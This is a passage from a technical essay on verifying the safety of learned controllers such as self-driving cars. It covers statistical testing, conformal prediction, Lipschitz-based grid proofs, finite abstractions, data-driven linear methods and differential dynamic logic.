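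Fresh runs of the whole closed loop also avoid a weakness in the scenario guarantee for certificates. In that guarantee, ε limits the share of sampled *states* at which an inequality fails, not the share of drives that end in a crash. A five-minute drive with a decision every half second passes through 600 states, and the controller may steer towards those where the inequality fails. A car whose certificate holds at 99.9% of states can therefore still crash on far more than 0.1% of its drives.

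### Stopping when the evidence is clear

A test with a fixed number of runs wastes effort when the answer is clear early. Statistical model checking avoids this by checking after each run whether more are needed. Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2013), in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*, applied this method to a simulated fuel controller for a petrol engine. The controller compensates when one sensor fails and shuts the engine down when two or more fail. The researchers added random sensor faults and checked whether, with at least a required probability, the engine runs for 100 seconds without the fuel flow staying at zero for a full second. The time limit is necessary because a simulation must end before its result can be checked.

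After each simulation, Zuliani and colleagues' program computes the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the results so far if the requirement holds, divided by their probability if it does not. The program accepts the requirement when this ratio exceeds 1,000, rejects it when the ratio falls below 1/1,000, and otherwise simulates again. The calculation needs a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each value of the unknown probability seemed beforehand. Zuliani and colleagues prove that this procedure gives a wrong answer with probability at most 1/1,000.

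The program needed two simulations to conclude that the probability fell short of the required 0.99 when one sensor failed every three seconds on average and the other two every seven or eight. When each sensor failed about every 30 seconds, it accepted after 239 simulations. The hardest case took 1,626 because the true probability, about 0.98, was very close to the threshold. That case ran for 67 minutes on an old desktop computer, with about one second spent on the statistics and the rest on simulation. Zuliani and colleagues put the limit of methods that compute such probabilities numerically at about 10⁷ to 10⁸ states. They had used the statistical method on a model of a cancer-related signalling pathway with about 10⁴⁰ states.

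The figure of 239 simulations depends on the prior. By their formula, the ratio passes 1,000 after 239 simulations at the earliest, and only if all of them succeed. The test in the table above would need 688 runs without a failure to bound the violation probability at 0.01 with 99.9% confidence. The Bayesian program needs fewer because its prior gives the engine an even chance of meeting the requirement. An engine just below the threshold would still pass all 239 simulations about 9% of the time. The error bound of 1/1,000 therefore holds on average over the prior, not for each engine, so relying on it requires an assumption about the engine.

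### Conformal prediction

The methods so far classify each run as safe or unsafe. Conformal prediction instead puts a limit on a measured quantity. Suppose the car predicts its stopping distance, and an engineer records the prediction error in each of K trial stops. To get a limit that the next error will stay within with probability at least 1 − δ, the engineer sorts the K errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 trial stops and δ = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest error.

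If nothing distinguishes the next stop from the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 recorded errors. In 95 of those places, it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. The proof works for any predictor, although a poor one gives a uselessly large limit.

The condition that nothing distinguishes the next stop is called *exchangeability*. Formally, shuffling the K + 1 errors must not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but independence is not necessary. If all the stops use the same car with the same unknown brake wear, the errors are dependent but still exchangeable. If the brakes wear down during the trials, the errors are not exchangeable, because the next stop has the most worn brakes, and the guarantee fails.

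Lindemann and colleagues apply the method to a simulated robot that knows two locations only through noisy sensors and must pass within 0.6 of both with 95% probability. They first find a limit C on the sensor error, then plan a path that passes within 0.6 − C of the measured locations. When they repeated the calibration 500 times each with 100, 500 and 1,000 samples, the limit held in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of cases, respectively.

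A finite limit requires K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ, which is only 999 trials for δ = 0.001. This is far fewer than 13,809, but the guarantee is weaker. Lindemann and colleagues explain that the probability covers the random choice of calibration data as well as the next run. With 999 trials, the limit is the largest error recorded, and some sets of trials contain no large errors by luck. For about 37% of such sets, the true chance of exceeding the limit is above 0.001. Reducing that 37% to one in a million again takes 13,809 trials. Lindemann and colleagues also describe a version of the method that gives this stronger guarantee directly.

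The guarantee is also an average over driving conditions. If 5% of stops are on ice, a limit that holds 97% of the time on dry roads and 57% of the time on ice still holds 95% of the time overall. No method can guarantee 95% in every condition without further assumptions.

### When steep motions are improbable

Platzer and Clarke's positive result uses probability differently. It assumes that steep motions are improbable, meaning that the chance of a slope above b tends to zero as b grows. The chance of a right answer then tends to 1 as the grid becomes finer.

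In the eleven-point example from the previous section, the largest tested value was 0.5, the limit was 0.9, and no state was more than 0.05 from a tested one. To break the limit between tests, the law would have to rise by 0.4 over a distance of at most 0.05, so its slope would have to reach at least 8. The chance that the engineer wrongly declares the system safe is therefore no greater than the chance that the law is that steep. Halving the grid spacing raises the necessary slope to 16.

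Here the probability is over which system the engineer faces, not over which drive comes next. Trials of one car do not show how often cars in general have steep dynamics, so that information must come from another source, such as experience with similar designs. The theorem also needs the distribution of slopes to produce a number, and because it relies on a grid, the work it requires still grows exponentially with dimension. Random testing of a finished controller avoids both problems, but it only bounds how often failures occur and cannot show that no bad state exists.

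### Miles on the road

Self-driving cars are the obvious place to apply random testing, since every mile on public roads is a trial under real conditions. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, that test fleets would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing fleets would take tens or even hundreds of years to cover that distance. GlobalSpec quoted Paddock as saying that the most any developer had logged was about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

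The lower end of this range comes from the zero-failure formula. American roads at the time had about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet must drive ln(20) divided by that rate, or about 270 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need over 12 years. A fleet that causes 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would have to drive roughly 5 billion miles to show the improvement with the same confidence.

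In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. On his reading of the RAND graph, a million miles would be enough to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers. A hundred cars could cover that in a year at 10,000 miles each. He argued that seat belts and airbags would still keep most crashes from becoming fatal. This makes testing practical, but it assumes that driverless cars have the same mix of mild and severe crashes as human drivers. A car that avoids most parking scrapes but occasionally fails to detect a lorry at high speed would do well on Bishop's measure.

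Fleets have since driven much further. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, announced in July 2025 that its cars had covered 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is still too little to establish whether they have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers, because a fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would have about one chance in three of driving that far without a fatal crash.

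A distance like this is more than enough to assess more common events. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over the same miles and the fleet had 50. The difference would be five times the typical random variation, too large for luck to plausibly explain. It is harder to find out how many crashes human drivers would have had. Taxis that work mainly in mapped city districts with mild winters face different risks from the average car, and people often do not report minor crashes, whereas a fleet's sensors record them. Driving more miles does not reduce these problems. Such miles also could not have justified the original decision to carry passengers, since many of them were driven with passengers on board.

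### Runs from the wrong distribution

All of these guarantees except Platzer and Clarke's require the test runs to come from the same distribution as the runs in deployment. Samari and colleagues observe that the scenario approach needs many independent restarts of the system, which in practice usually requires a simulator. Lindemann and colleagues point out that even a photorealistic simulator always differs from reality.

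The standard way to handle distribution shift is robust conformal prediction, which raises the limit on the error so that it holds for every distribution within a stated distance of the one that produced the data. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) applies this to whole trajectories to predict, while a system is running, whether it will violate its specification. Lindemann and colleagues warn that a large shift can make the limit infinite, and therefore useless.

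Even a small difference between the simulator and the road matters when the permitted violation probability is tiny. One common measure of this difference, total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the simulator and the road differ by 0.01 on this measure, a violation probability of 0.001 in the simulator guarantees only that the probability on the road is at most 0.011. Showing that the distance is below 0.001 would probably take about as many real drives as the simulator was meant to save.

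If only the mix of conditions has changed and the engineer knows by how much, reweighting the trials restores the guarantee. For example, if the car moves to a city with more ice, icy trials get more weight. Lindemann and colleagues also describe an adaptive method that makes no assumption about the distribution and raises its limit after each error that exceeds it. But it guarantees only the long-run share of such errors, which is adequate for a weather forecast but not for a car, where one error may cause a crash.

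### Rare failures over many runs

With a violation probability of 0.001 per drive, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent drives is 63%. The limit should therefore be set for all the drives together. To keep the chance of failure over 1,000 drives at 1%, each drive needs a violation probability of about 0.00001, which takes about 1.4 million runs without a violation to verify. A simulator can do that many, but a fleet that makes a billion trips a year and may fail only once would need about 14 billion, and the simulator would have to represent events that happen once in a billion trips.

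No finite number of runs N can reduce the violation probability to zero. Samari and colleagues consider any remaining probability unacceptable for some safety-critical systems, so they turn to Lipschitz conditions, which can eliminate it (see the next section).

Fulton and Platzer's objection to ignoring disturbances with a 5% chance is weak here, because random testing does not ignore them. If a disturbance affects 5% of drives, it will appear in about 690 of the 13,809 test drives, and a controller that cannot handle it will almost certainly fail. Their objection is much stronger for rarer events. A disturbance that affects one drive in 20,000 has a 50% chance of appearing in none of the tests. A proof that covers every disturbance within fixed bounds covers that one if it lies within them. Random testing can include disturbances outside those bounds, but it samples each disturbance only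 as often as it occurs.

### Restarting the count

The guarantee covers only the fixed version of the controller that was tested, so after a software update the count of runs without failure restarts at zero. An engineer using a simulator could repeat the test every night. If each run takes about 2.5 seconds, as in Zuliani and colleagues' engine simulations, 13,809 runs take less than ten hours on one old desktop computer.

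An update that changes driving software only a little can keep most of the old evidence. The engineer feeds recorded sensor data from earlier drives to the new software and checks whether it would have chosen the same actions. If it would have acted differently on at most a fraction q of drives, its violation probability exceeds that of the old version by at most q. No new driving is necessary, because the recording stays valid until the first different action. A newly trained network may act slightly differently on almost every drive, which makes q close to 1 and the bound useless. A fleet that drives 22 million miles a year would then have to restart its 12-year test for deaths.

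## The case for assuming a known rate of change or a known form of equation

Random testing always leaves some chance of failure. An engineer who knows how fast outcomes can change between neighbouring states can rule out that chance. An engineer who knows the form of the equations, for instance that they are linear, can draw conclusions about states far from any test. With either kind of knowledge, the engineer can use a finite number of trials to establish a result for every state, but cannot get that knowledge from the trials alone.

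### How a Lipschitz constant turns tests into a proof

Let h(x) be the amount by which the outcome from state x exceeds its limit, so that the requirement is h(x) ≤ 0. Suppose h has the Lipschitz constant L, and divide the state space into cells in which no point is farther than r from the cell's centre. If

h(c) ≤ −L·r at the centre c of every cell,

then h(x) ≤ 0 at every state x. To see why, take any x and the centre c of its cell. Moving from c to x changes h by at most L·r, so

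h(x) ≤ h(c) + L·r ≤ −L·r + L·r = 0.

Each test must therefore pass with a margin of L·r. In the eleven-test example, the margin is 0.4 and r is 0.05, so the tests prove every state safe if the engineer knows that L is at most 8. The unsafe rival law g has slopes of up to 0.5 + 7π, or about 22.5, so a bound of 8 rules it out.

An engineer who can guarantee only L = 22.5 needs 28 tests, one at the centre of each of 28 equal cells. If the law is x/2, the highest reading is 0.491, and adding 22.5/56, or 0.402, gives 0.893, which is below the limit of 0.9. If the law is g, at least one reading must exceed 0.498, since otherwise the lemma would imply that g is safe.

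The tests can also be random. Samari and colleagues note that a Lipschitz condition then removes the violation probability from the guarantee and leaves only the confidence. Suppose the engineer divides the interval into 57 cells and tests random states until each cell very probably contains one. A tested state may lie at the edge of its cell, so another state in the cell can be up to 1/57 away, but 0.5 + 22.5/57 is still below 0.9. After N tests, the chance that some cell is empty is at most 57 · (56/57)ᴺ, which falls below one in a million at N = 1,009. That is 36 times as many tests as the regular grid needs, but fewer than a tenth of the 13,809 clean runs that showed only that the violation probability was below 0.001.

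### Measurement error and motion over time

Platzer and Clarke's impossibility theorem has a constructive counterpart that allows for inexact measurements. Platzer and Clarke assume a known bound b on the derivative, a grid in which every state lies within δg of a grid point, and an error below δc in each evaluation. By the mean value theorem, the outcome at any state differs from the outcome at the nearest grid point by less than b·δg. A step function that keeps each computed value constant across its cell therefore differs from the true motion by less than

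b·δg + δc

everywhere. In the eleven-test example, readings accurate to 0.01 lower the largest admissible slope from 8 to 7.8.

Their program uses this bound in a loop. It computes the image on a coarse grid, enlarges it by the error bound, and checks whether the enlarged image touches the bad set. If it does not, the system is safe. If it does, the program halves the grid spacing and tries again, until the error bound is smaller than any margin a sound design should have. If the enlarged image still touches the bad set, the program reports the system as fragile, meaning that a tiny disturbance might push it into the bad set. Knowing b guarantees that the search ends, which it otherwise might not, but the program may reject a system that is safe by only a small margin.

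Guarantees get much weaker when the motion comes from a differential equation x′ = f(x) and the engineer knows only a Lipschitz constant ℓ for f. Two solutions that start a distance r apart can then be up to e^(ℓt) · r apart at time t. Platzer and Clarke point out that this bound is tight in general, because solutions of x′ = ℓx separate at exactly that rate. For a car it is far too pessimistic. If two cars start side by side with speeds that differ by 0.01 m/s and accelerate equally, they are 0.1 m apart after ten seconds, but the bound, with ℓ = 1, is 220 m.

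### What a grid costs

Suppose L = 10, every test passes with a margin of 0.1, and the state space is a cube with sides of length 1. The lemma requires a half-width of 0.1/10 = 0.01, which means 50 cells along each side. That makes 2,500 cells in two dimensions and about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ in six. At 1,000 trials a second, testing every cell takes 2.5 seconds in two dimensions and about six months in six.

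A cautious estimate of the constant therefore requires many more cells. Doubling L to 20 multiplies the six-dimensional count by 64, to 10¹². The counts also depend on how distance is defined, which here is the largest difference between two states in any one coordinate. If the constant refers to straight-line distance instead, L = 10 requires about 3.5 × 10¹² cells, because the corners of a six-dimensional cell are √6 times as far from its centre as the faces are.

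No arrangement of the tests avoids exponential growth in the worst case, as Chow and Tsitsiklis showed for optimal control. The tests must also start from prescribed states, with one test per action in each state, which is rarely practical on a real machine. Samari and colleagues consider the approach suited mainly to simulators.

### Finite abstractions

The grid lemma covers one step, so to cover many, engineers build a *finite abstraction*, a finite-state system that stands in for the continuous one. Each cell becomes a single state. An arrow runs from one cell to another if, given the Lipschitz constant, some continuous state in the first cell might move into the second.

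The law is again x/2, and the engineer knows that L = 1. Five cells of width 0.2 have centres at 0.1, 0.3 and so on, so every state is within 0.1 of its cell's centre. The next state from anywhere in a cell is therefore within 0.1 of the one measured from the centre.

| Cell | Next state measured from the centre | Possible next states | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0 to 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.15 | A |
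| B: 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 | A, B |
| C: 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 | A, B |
| D: 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.45 | B, C |
| E: 0.8 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 | B, C |

No arrow leads to D or E, so the state never exceeds 0.6 after the first step. Five one-step tests and a known constant are enough to guarantee this for any number of steps.

The abstraction also allows behaviour that the real system lacks. Cell B has an arrow to itself, so the finite system could stay in B forever, whereas under x/2 the state soon drops below 0.2. Five cells are too coarse to prove this drop, but ten cells of half the width are enough. Samari and colleagues call an abstraction *sound* if every guarantee proved on it carries over to the real system. Failing to find a guarantee on a sound abstraction doesn't show that none exists for the real system, unless the abstraction is also *complete*.

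To design a controller, the engineer draws a separate set of arrows for each action. A program then looks in each cell for an action whose arrows all avoid the bad cells. This amounts to a game in which the controller picks the action and an opponent picks the arrow, and a winning strategy is a safe controller for the real machine.

Memory often runs out before time does. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023), in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment*, explain that the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimensions of both state and action, and the table of arrows grows with the square of the number of abstract states. For 2,500 cells, there may be 6.25 million arrows per action. For 1.6 × 10¹⁰ cells, there may be more than 10²⁰. They train a neural network on the entire table, measure its error on every entry, and enlarge its outputs accordingly, so that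 the compressed version still contains every arrow. They store the finished controller as another network plus a list of the cells where that network is wrong. On their benchmarks, this cut memory use by a factor of about 130,000 on average during design and 7,000 in the deployed controller. Training still requires generating the full table and keeping it on disk, so the method reduces the effect of the exponential growth but doesn't remove it.

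### Learning on the cells

A learner can also benefit from a finite abstraction without anyone constructing it. *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues, 2020) gives the learner only the cell that contains the current state. The learner is then interacting with a finite system whose transition probabilities are unknown, so tabular Q-learning applies. The learner receives a reward of 1 if it completes its task within T steps, so its expected reward is its probability of success.

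For any fixed policy, Lavaei and colleagues bound the difference between the success probabilities in the real system and in the finite one by

ε = T · δ · H · V.

Here δ is the largest distance between two points of the same cell, H is a Lipschitz constant for the probability density of the next state, and V is the size of the set of states the task involves. Replacing the true density by its value at one point of the cell causes an error of at most δ·H. This error adds up to at most δ·H·V over the set and ε over T steps. They conclude that if the learning algorithm converges on the finite system, it approaches a policy whose success probability is within 2ε of the best possible.

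One test of the method used a simulated room whose heater must keep the temperature between 19 and 21 °C for ten steps. With cells 0.01 °C wide, the learner estimated its success probability at 0.970 after a million episodes. The optimum for the finite system, computed from the known equations, was 0.975. The reported ε was 0.247, so the theorem guarantees only that the learner converges to a policy whose success probability is within 0.49 of the best, though the controller evidently did much better than that. With cells 0.05 °C wide, ε was 1.23, which gives no guarantee because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

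For linear systems with added noise, H is inversely proportional to the noise's standard deviation, so halving that deviation doubles ε. The bound is therefore weakest for precise machines, and it also weakens as the horizon grows. Another problem is that the theorem's finite system starts every step from one representative point of a cell. A simulator could reset the state to that point after each step, but a real machine continues from wherever it is in the cell. Its data would therefore come from a slightly different system, and the paper does not bound this discrepancy separately.

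Lavaei and colleagues also trained a controller to steer a seven-dimensional model of a BMW 320i around an accident on a two-lane road. A table was impractical for this model, so they used a neural network. They showed 100 simulated runs. They acknowledge that the training method has no convergence guarantee, so the theorem does not cover this controller.

Grover and colleagues removed the fixed horizon. They assume a known Lipschitz constant C for the *value* of a state, which is the highest probability with which any controller can ever reach a target from that state. If C = 1 and one state has a value of at least 0.8, every state within a distance of 0.3 has a value of at least 0.5. Their program stores lower and upper bounds for finitely many state-action pairs and uses C to extend them to all other pairs, taking the tightest bound that any stored pair gives. To update a pair, it averages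 the current bounds over the possible next states, which spreads information backwards from the target. The user can stop the program at any time, and the error is at most the gap between the two bounds.

The assumption about C is weaker than it may appear, because the value can be smooth even when the dynamics are not. In one of their examples, states and actions lie between 0 and 1. An action larger than the state leads to the target at 1, and a smaller one leads to 0. The outcome jumps where the action equals the state, but the value is the same everywhere because action 1 reaches the target from every state.

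Two other assumptions are more demanding. The program must be able to bound averages over the next state, and running a simulator once is not enough for that. Whatever the controller does, the system must also eventually reach either the target or a known set of states from which the target is unreachable. Otherwise the upper bounds may never fall. If two states lead only to each other and both start with an upper bound of 1, each update gives each state the other's bound, so both stay at 1 even though neither state can reach the target.

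Grover and colleagues call their program a proof of concept. In one dimension, it brought the bounds to within 0.05 of each other in 9 seconds. In two dimensions, it took 620 seconds to bring them to within 0.1.

### Where the constant comes from

All these methods take the constant as given, and the main objection is that samples cannot certify it. The obvious estimate, the steepest slope between any two tests, can never exceed the true constant, but a proof requires an upper bound on that constant. In the eleven-test example, the estimate is 0.5 for both x/2 and g, although the true constant of g is about 22.5.

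Grover and colleagues' periodic system shows that long-run probabilities have the same problem. With k periods, a state s between 0 and 1/k moves to the target with probability |1 − 2ks| and otherwise to a trap. Every larger state moves left by 1/k until it reaches that first interval. When k = 10, the eleven states 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 all reach the target with certainty, while the state 0.05 never does. An engineer who tested only those eleven states would estimate a Lipschitz constant of 0 instead of the true value, 20.

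Lavaei and colleagues suggest estimating the density of the next state from recorded trajectories and computing the steepest slope of the estimate. The result converges to the true value as the data grow, but with finite data it may be too low. Their theorem requires a true upper bound on the slope, so the guarantee holds only if the estimate is not too low.

Engineers can often calculate an upper bound from the system's equation and the controller's weights. Half a second after a car at speed v chooses an acceleration u, its speed is v + 0.5u, which changes by 1 per unit of v and by 0.5 per unit of u. If the controller's output changes by at most Lπ per unit of speed, the closed loop has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + 0.5·Lπ. For Lπ = 20, this is 11. Because the network's weights are known, engineers can bound Lπ without trials by multiplying together the largest factor by which each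 layer can stretch a difference between inputs. This bound is valid but often very loose.

A controller that switches abruptly between braking and accelerating has no Lipschitz constant. When the locations of such jumps are known, Grover and colleagues divide the state space along them and bound a state's value using only tests from the same region. Their example is a robot near a cliff, where one small step to the side makes the goal unreachable. Dividing the state space also lets an engineer use a small constant on flat ground and a large one only on hills. Gaussian-process models, discussed in a later section, replace the constant with a statistical assumption about smoothness.

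DryVR, a verification tool that Chuchu Fan, Bolun Qi and colleagues presented in 2017, learns the sensitivity from simulated runs, so its guarantee is probabilistic. It assumes that two runs which start a distance r apart are at most K · e^(γt) · r apart at time t, with K and γ unknown. The tool takes logarithms and looks for a straight line, ln K + γt, that lies above every observed point. It then surrounds each simulated run with a tube of the learned width and checks whether any tube touches the bad set. The tubes can be narrow because γ reflects how fast runs actually separate and may be negative.

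The line has two adjustable numbers, so by the scenario formula about 16,700 independent samples are enough to bound the violation probability at 0.001 with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. A violation occurs when two randomly chosen runs, compared at a random time, separate faster than the learned bound allows. Such sampling would quickly reveal a law like g, which is steep over most of its range, but it could miss a single narrow spike. The guarantee is again statistical, although the learned bound can be reused for many requirements.

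### One trajectory of a linear system

Knowing the form of the equations reduces the data needed far more than knowing a constant does. Let x be a car's deviation from its cruising speed and u the change in its throttle setting, and suppose that one step later the deviation is

x⁺ = a·x + b·u,

where a and b are unknown. An engineer records two steps of one drive. With x = 10 and u = 4, the deviation changes to 11, and then with u = 0 it changes to 9.9. This gives the equations 11 = 10a + 4b and 9.9 = 11a, so a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. If the form is right and the measurements are exact, these two steps determine what happens at every speed and throttle setting.

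Some drives do not provide enough information to determine a and b. If x = 10 and u = 2 keep the car at x = 10, the data give only 10 = 10a + 2b, which holds for a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 but also for a = 1 and b = 0, in which case the throttle does nothing. An hour of such driving only repeats the same equation. The steady drive produces only the column (10, 2), whereas the informative drive produces (10, 4) and (11, 0), which are not multiples of each other. In general, with n state variables and m action variables, the matrix whose columns are the recorded state-action pairs must have rank n + m. Meeting this *rank condition* takes at least n + m steps, or six for a car with four state dimensions and two action dimensions, compared with 1.6 × 10¹⁰ cells for the grid.

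If a linear controller such as u = −0.3x produced the data, every column is a multiple of (1, −0.3), so the condition fails no matter how long the recording is. The throttle has to vary independently of the speed for the condition to hold.

The engineer can also design a controller without computing a and b. Any weighted sum of the recorded steps is another step the system could take. With weights of −0.2 and 3/11, the recorded deviations 10 and 11 combine to 1, the throttle settings 4 and 0 combine to −0.8, and the next deviations 11 and 9.9 combine to 0.5. The rule u = −0.8x therefore halves the deviation at every step, indefinitely and from any starting state. Samari and colleagues call such methods *direct*, and those that first identify a model and then reason about it *indirect*. They favour direct methods partly because the error of an identified model is hard to quantify.

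This line of work traces back to the fundamental lemma, which Jan Willems and colleagues published in 2005. The lemma applies to linear systems whose actions can steer the state anywhere, and lets the engineer plan a sufficiently rich experiment in advance. To cover all trajectories of length ℓ, the engineer cuts the sequence of actions into overlapping windows of length n + ℓ and writes each window as a column of a matrix. If no row of this matrix is a combination of the others, every trajectory of length ℓ is a weighted sum of pieces of the single recorded trajectory. For the small example with ℓ = 1, the throttle settings 4, 0, 4 suffice, because the windows (4, 0) and (0, 4) are not multiples of each other. In general, the experiment needs at least (m + 1)(n + ℓ) − 1 steps. For the six-dimensional car, that is 14 steps for ℓ = 1 and 41 for ℓ = 10.

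Real measurements include disturbances, so two steps no longer determine a and b exactly. If a disturbance of at most 0.1 affects each step, the recorded drive is consistent with any a between 0.891 and 0.909 and with values of b between about 0.45 and 0.55. The engineer must prove that the requirement holds for every consistent pair. Under u = −0.8x, every such pair multiplies the deviation by a factor between 0.45 and 0.55 before the next disturbance, so the deviation eventually stays below about 0.22. The proof depends on the bound of 0.1, and as with a Lipschitz constant, a recording can show that the bound is too small but not that it is large enough.

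Overestimating a Lipschitz constant wastes trials and makes the result more cautious, but the proof remains valid. There is no similar way to err on the side of caution when assuming a form of equation. For example, an engineer who records only gentle braking and assumes linearity will predict that pressing the pedal five times as hard slows the car five times as much, but under hard braking the tyres start to slip.

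### Polynomial systems

The rank condition extends to polynomial equations if the engineer knows which terms may occur. For example, air resistance might add a term c·x², so that x⁺ = a·x + c·x² + b·u. The equation is still linear in the unknown numbers a, b and c, so the engineer adds a row for x² to the matrix and requires rank 3, which three sufficiently different steps can provide. A degree-four polynomial in six state variables has 210 terms, so with two action variables the minimum is 212 steps, far fewer than the number of points in a six-dimensional grid.

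Knowing the degree also avoids Platzer and Clarke's impossibility theorem. If the engineer in the eleven-test example knows that the law is a polynomial of degree ten or less, eleven exact readings determine it, and it must be x/2. Any other polynomial that agrees with x/2 at all eleven points has degree at least eleven.

This use of the known form is sensitive to measurement noise. When a polynomial of degree ten is fitted through eleven evenly spaced points, errors in the readings can grow about thirtyfold between the points. Readings accurate to 0.01 can therefore leave an error of up to about 0.3, which is within the margin of 0.4, but readings accurate to 0.02 can leave an error of about 0.6, which exceeds it. The error would be smaller if the polynomial were known to have a lower degree or if more tests were run.

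The proof also needs more work after the equations are found. The law x/2 is easy to check for all states at once, but a polynomial with 210 terms needs the methods of the next three sections. Samari and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that methods for identifying models of general nonlinear systems still have notable limitations, and that these confine the indirect approach mainly to linear systems and particular nonlinear classes.

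### Monotone systems

Sometimes an engineer knows neither the rate of change nor the form of the equation, but does know that the system is *monotone*, meaning that ordered starting states lead to trajectories that stay ordered. Suppose two cars brake equally hard, and one starts at least as far along the road and at least as fast as the other. That car will stay at least as far along and at least as fast until both have stopped.

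Extreme trajectories then bound all the others. Suppose a car starts between 0 and 5 m along the road at 18 to 20 m/s, and its brakes deliver between 4 and 6 m/s². In the worst case, the car starts at 5 m and 20 m/s with the weakest brakes and stops at 55 m. In the best case, it starts at 0 m and 18 m/s with the strongest brakes and stops at 27 m. All other combinations stop in between, so two trials cover an infinite set of cases if the engineer can set the brakes to both extremes. In the eleven-test example, one test is enough if the law never decreases, because the reading of 0.5 at x = 1 is then the largest possible.

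The property to be proved must fit the order that a monotone system preserves. Proving that the system always stays before an obstacle requires only the trajectory that goes farthest, whereas proving that it stays within a lane requires a bound on each side. Samari and colleagues list biological, chemical and transport systems among those that are often monotone, and they note that for suitable classes of system, monotonicity can replace a Lipschitz assumption. Trials can refute monotonicity if two trajectories change order, but they cannot establish it, so the evidence for it has to come from physics.

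A learned controller can change the order of states even if the machine is monotone under any fixed command. Suppose it brakes above 20 m/s and accelerates otherwise, with the car's usual 5 m/s² of braking and 2 m/s² of acceleration. Half a second later, a car that started at 20.1 m/s has slowed to 17.6 m/s, while one that started at 20 m/s has reached 21 m/s, so testing only the fastest start would miss the higher speed.

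A finite abstraction avoids this problem because each set of transitions describes one cell under one fixed action. Two trials per action, from the lowest and highest corners of the cell, bound where the system can go from any state in that cell. The number of cells still grows exponentially with the dimension, but the engineer no longer needs to know a Lipschitz constant.

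## The case for proving safety from an explicit model

An engineer who can write down the whole system, with a program for the controller's options and differential equations for the motion, can prove it safe without running it. Fulton, Platzer and Mitsch take this approach in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*. With only a Lipschitz constant or a known form of equation, the engineer would still have to run the system to find out the rest.

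A safety proof from an explicit model works with symbols instead of measured numbers. A car that brakes at rate B from speed v stops after v²/(2B) metres, for every speed and every positive B. A proof that uses this formula can therefore cover uncountably many states at once, while a trial gives the stopping distance for only one speed and one set of brakes. Induction then extends the proof to any length of time.

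### The car as a hybrid program

A *hybrid program* is a short program that may contain differential equations. It has seven basic operations.

| Notation | Effect |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | Set x to the value of e |
| `x := *` | Set x to any real number |
| `?Q` | Continue if Q is true, otherwise abandon the run |
| `α ; β` | Run α, then β |
| `α ∪ β` | Run either α or β |
| `α*` | Repeat α any number of times, including zero |
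| `x′ = f(x) & Q` | Follow the differential equation for any length of time while Q stays true |

In this notation, the car from the first section becomes:

```
( ( (?C ; a := A)  ∪  a := −B ) ;
  d := * ; ?(dmin ≤ d ≤ dmax) ;
  t := 0 ; { p′ = v, v′ = a + d, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 and t ≤ T } )*
```

In the first line, the controller either accelerates, provided condition C is true, or brakes. The second line picks any disturbance between the two bounds. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) uses the same device, always following an arbitrary assignment with a test that narrows it down. In the third line, the car moves. The clock t forces the controller to choose again within T seconds, and the condition v ≥ 0 prevents braking from sending the car backwards. The star at the end repeats the cycle.

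*Differential dynamic logic*, or dL, is a language for making claims about such programs. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true in every state that program α can reach, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ is true in at least one of them. The safety claim for the car is

o − p > v² / (2(B − dmax)) → [car] p < o,

with the standing assumptions that A is positive and B exceeds dmax. In words, if the gap exceeds the braking distance at the start, then after all runs of the program, p is below o. The program may stop after any number of cycles and at any moment within a cycle, so "after all runs" covers every moment of every drive. A proof of the formula establishes it for all values of the letters, including A, B and T, and therefore for a whole range of cars.

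A claim of the form [α]φ covers only runs that pass every test they reach, so a program whose tests always fail satisfies every safety claim. The car avoids this problem because its braking option has no test and is always available.

### Why the model leaves the choice open

The program specifies when the car may accelerate but not when it does. Platzer recommends this because a complete description of a learned controller would make the model too complicated to analyse and would tie the proof to that one controller. Mitsch adds that putting a neural network into the model verbatim typically makes it infeasible to prove safety for unlimited time.

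Engineers call a program of this kind a *control envelope*. If a controller only picks actions that the envelope permits, the proof covers every drive it makes. A hand-written cruise control, a fuel-saving version and a neural network can therefore share one proof. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) argues that this makes it feasible to verify industrial controllers that are too complex to verify directly, because the envelope has to describe only the parts that matter for safety.

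An envelope allows more behaviour than any single controller, but it can be easier to prove safe. The proof for the car depends only on whether the gap is large enough when a controller accelerates, not on why it accelerates.

### Deriving the condition for accelerating

Suppose at first that there is no disturbance and that the program has no test C, so the car may accelerate at any time. Nobody can check infinitely many cycles one by one, so the proof needs a *loop invariant*. This is a condition that is true at the start, implies safety, and stays true through any further cycle. The natural candidate is that the gap exceeds the braking distance:

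o − p > v²/(2B).

The invariant is true at the start by assumption. It also implies safety, because v²/(2B) is never negative, so a gap larger than it must be positive. The remaining step is to show that one cycle preserves the invariant, whichever action the controller chooses.

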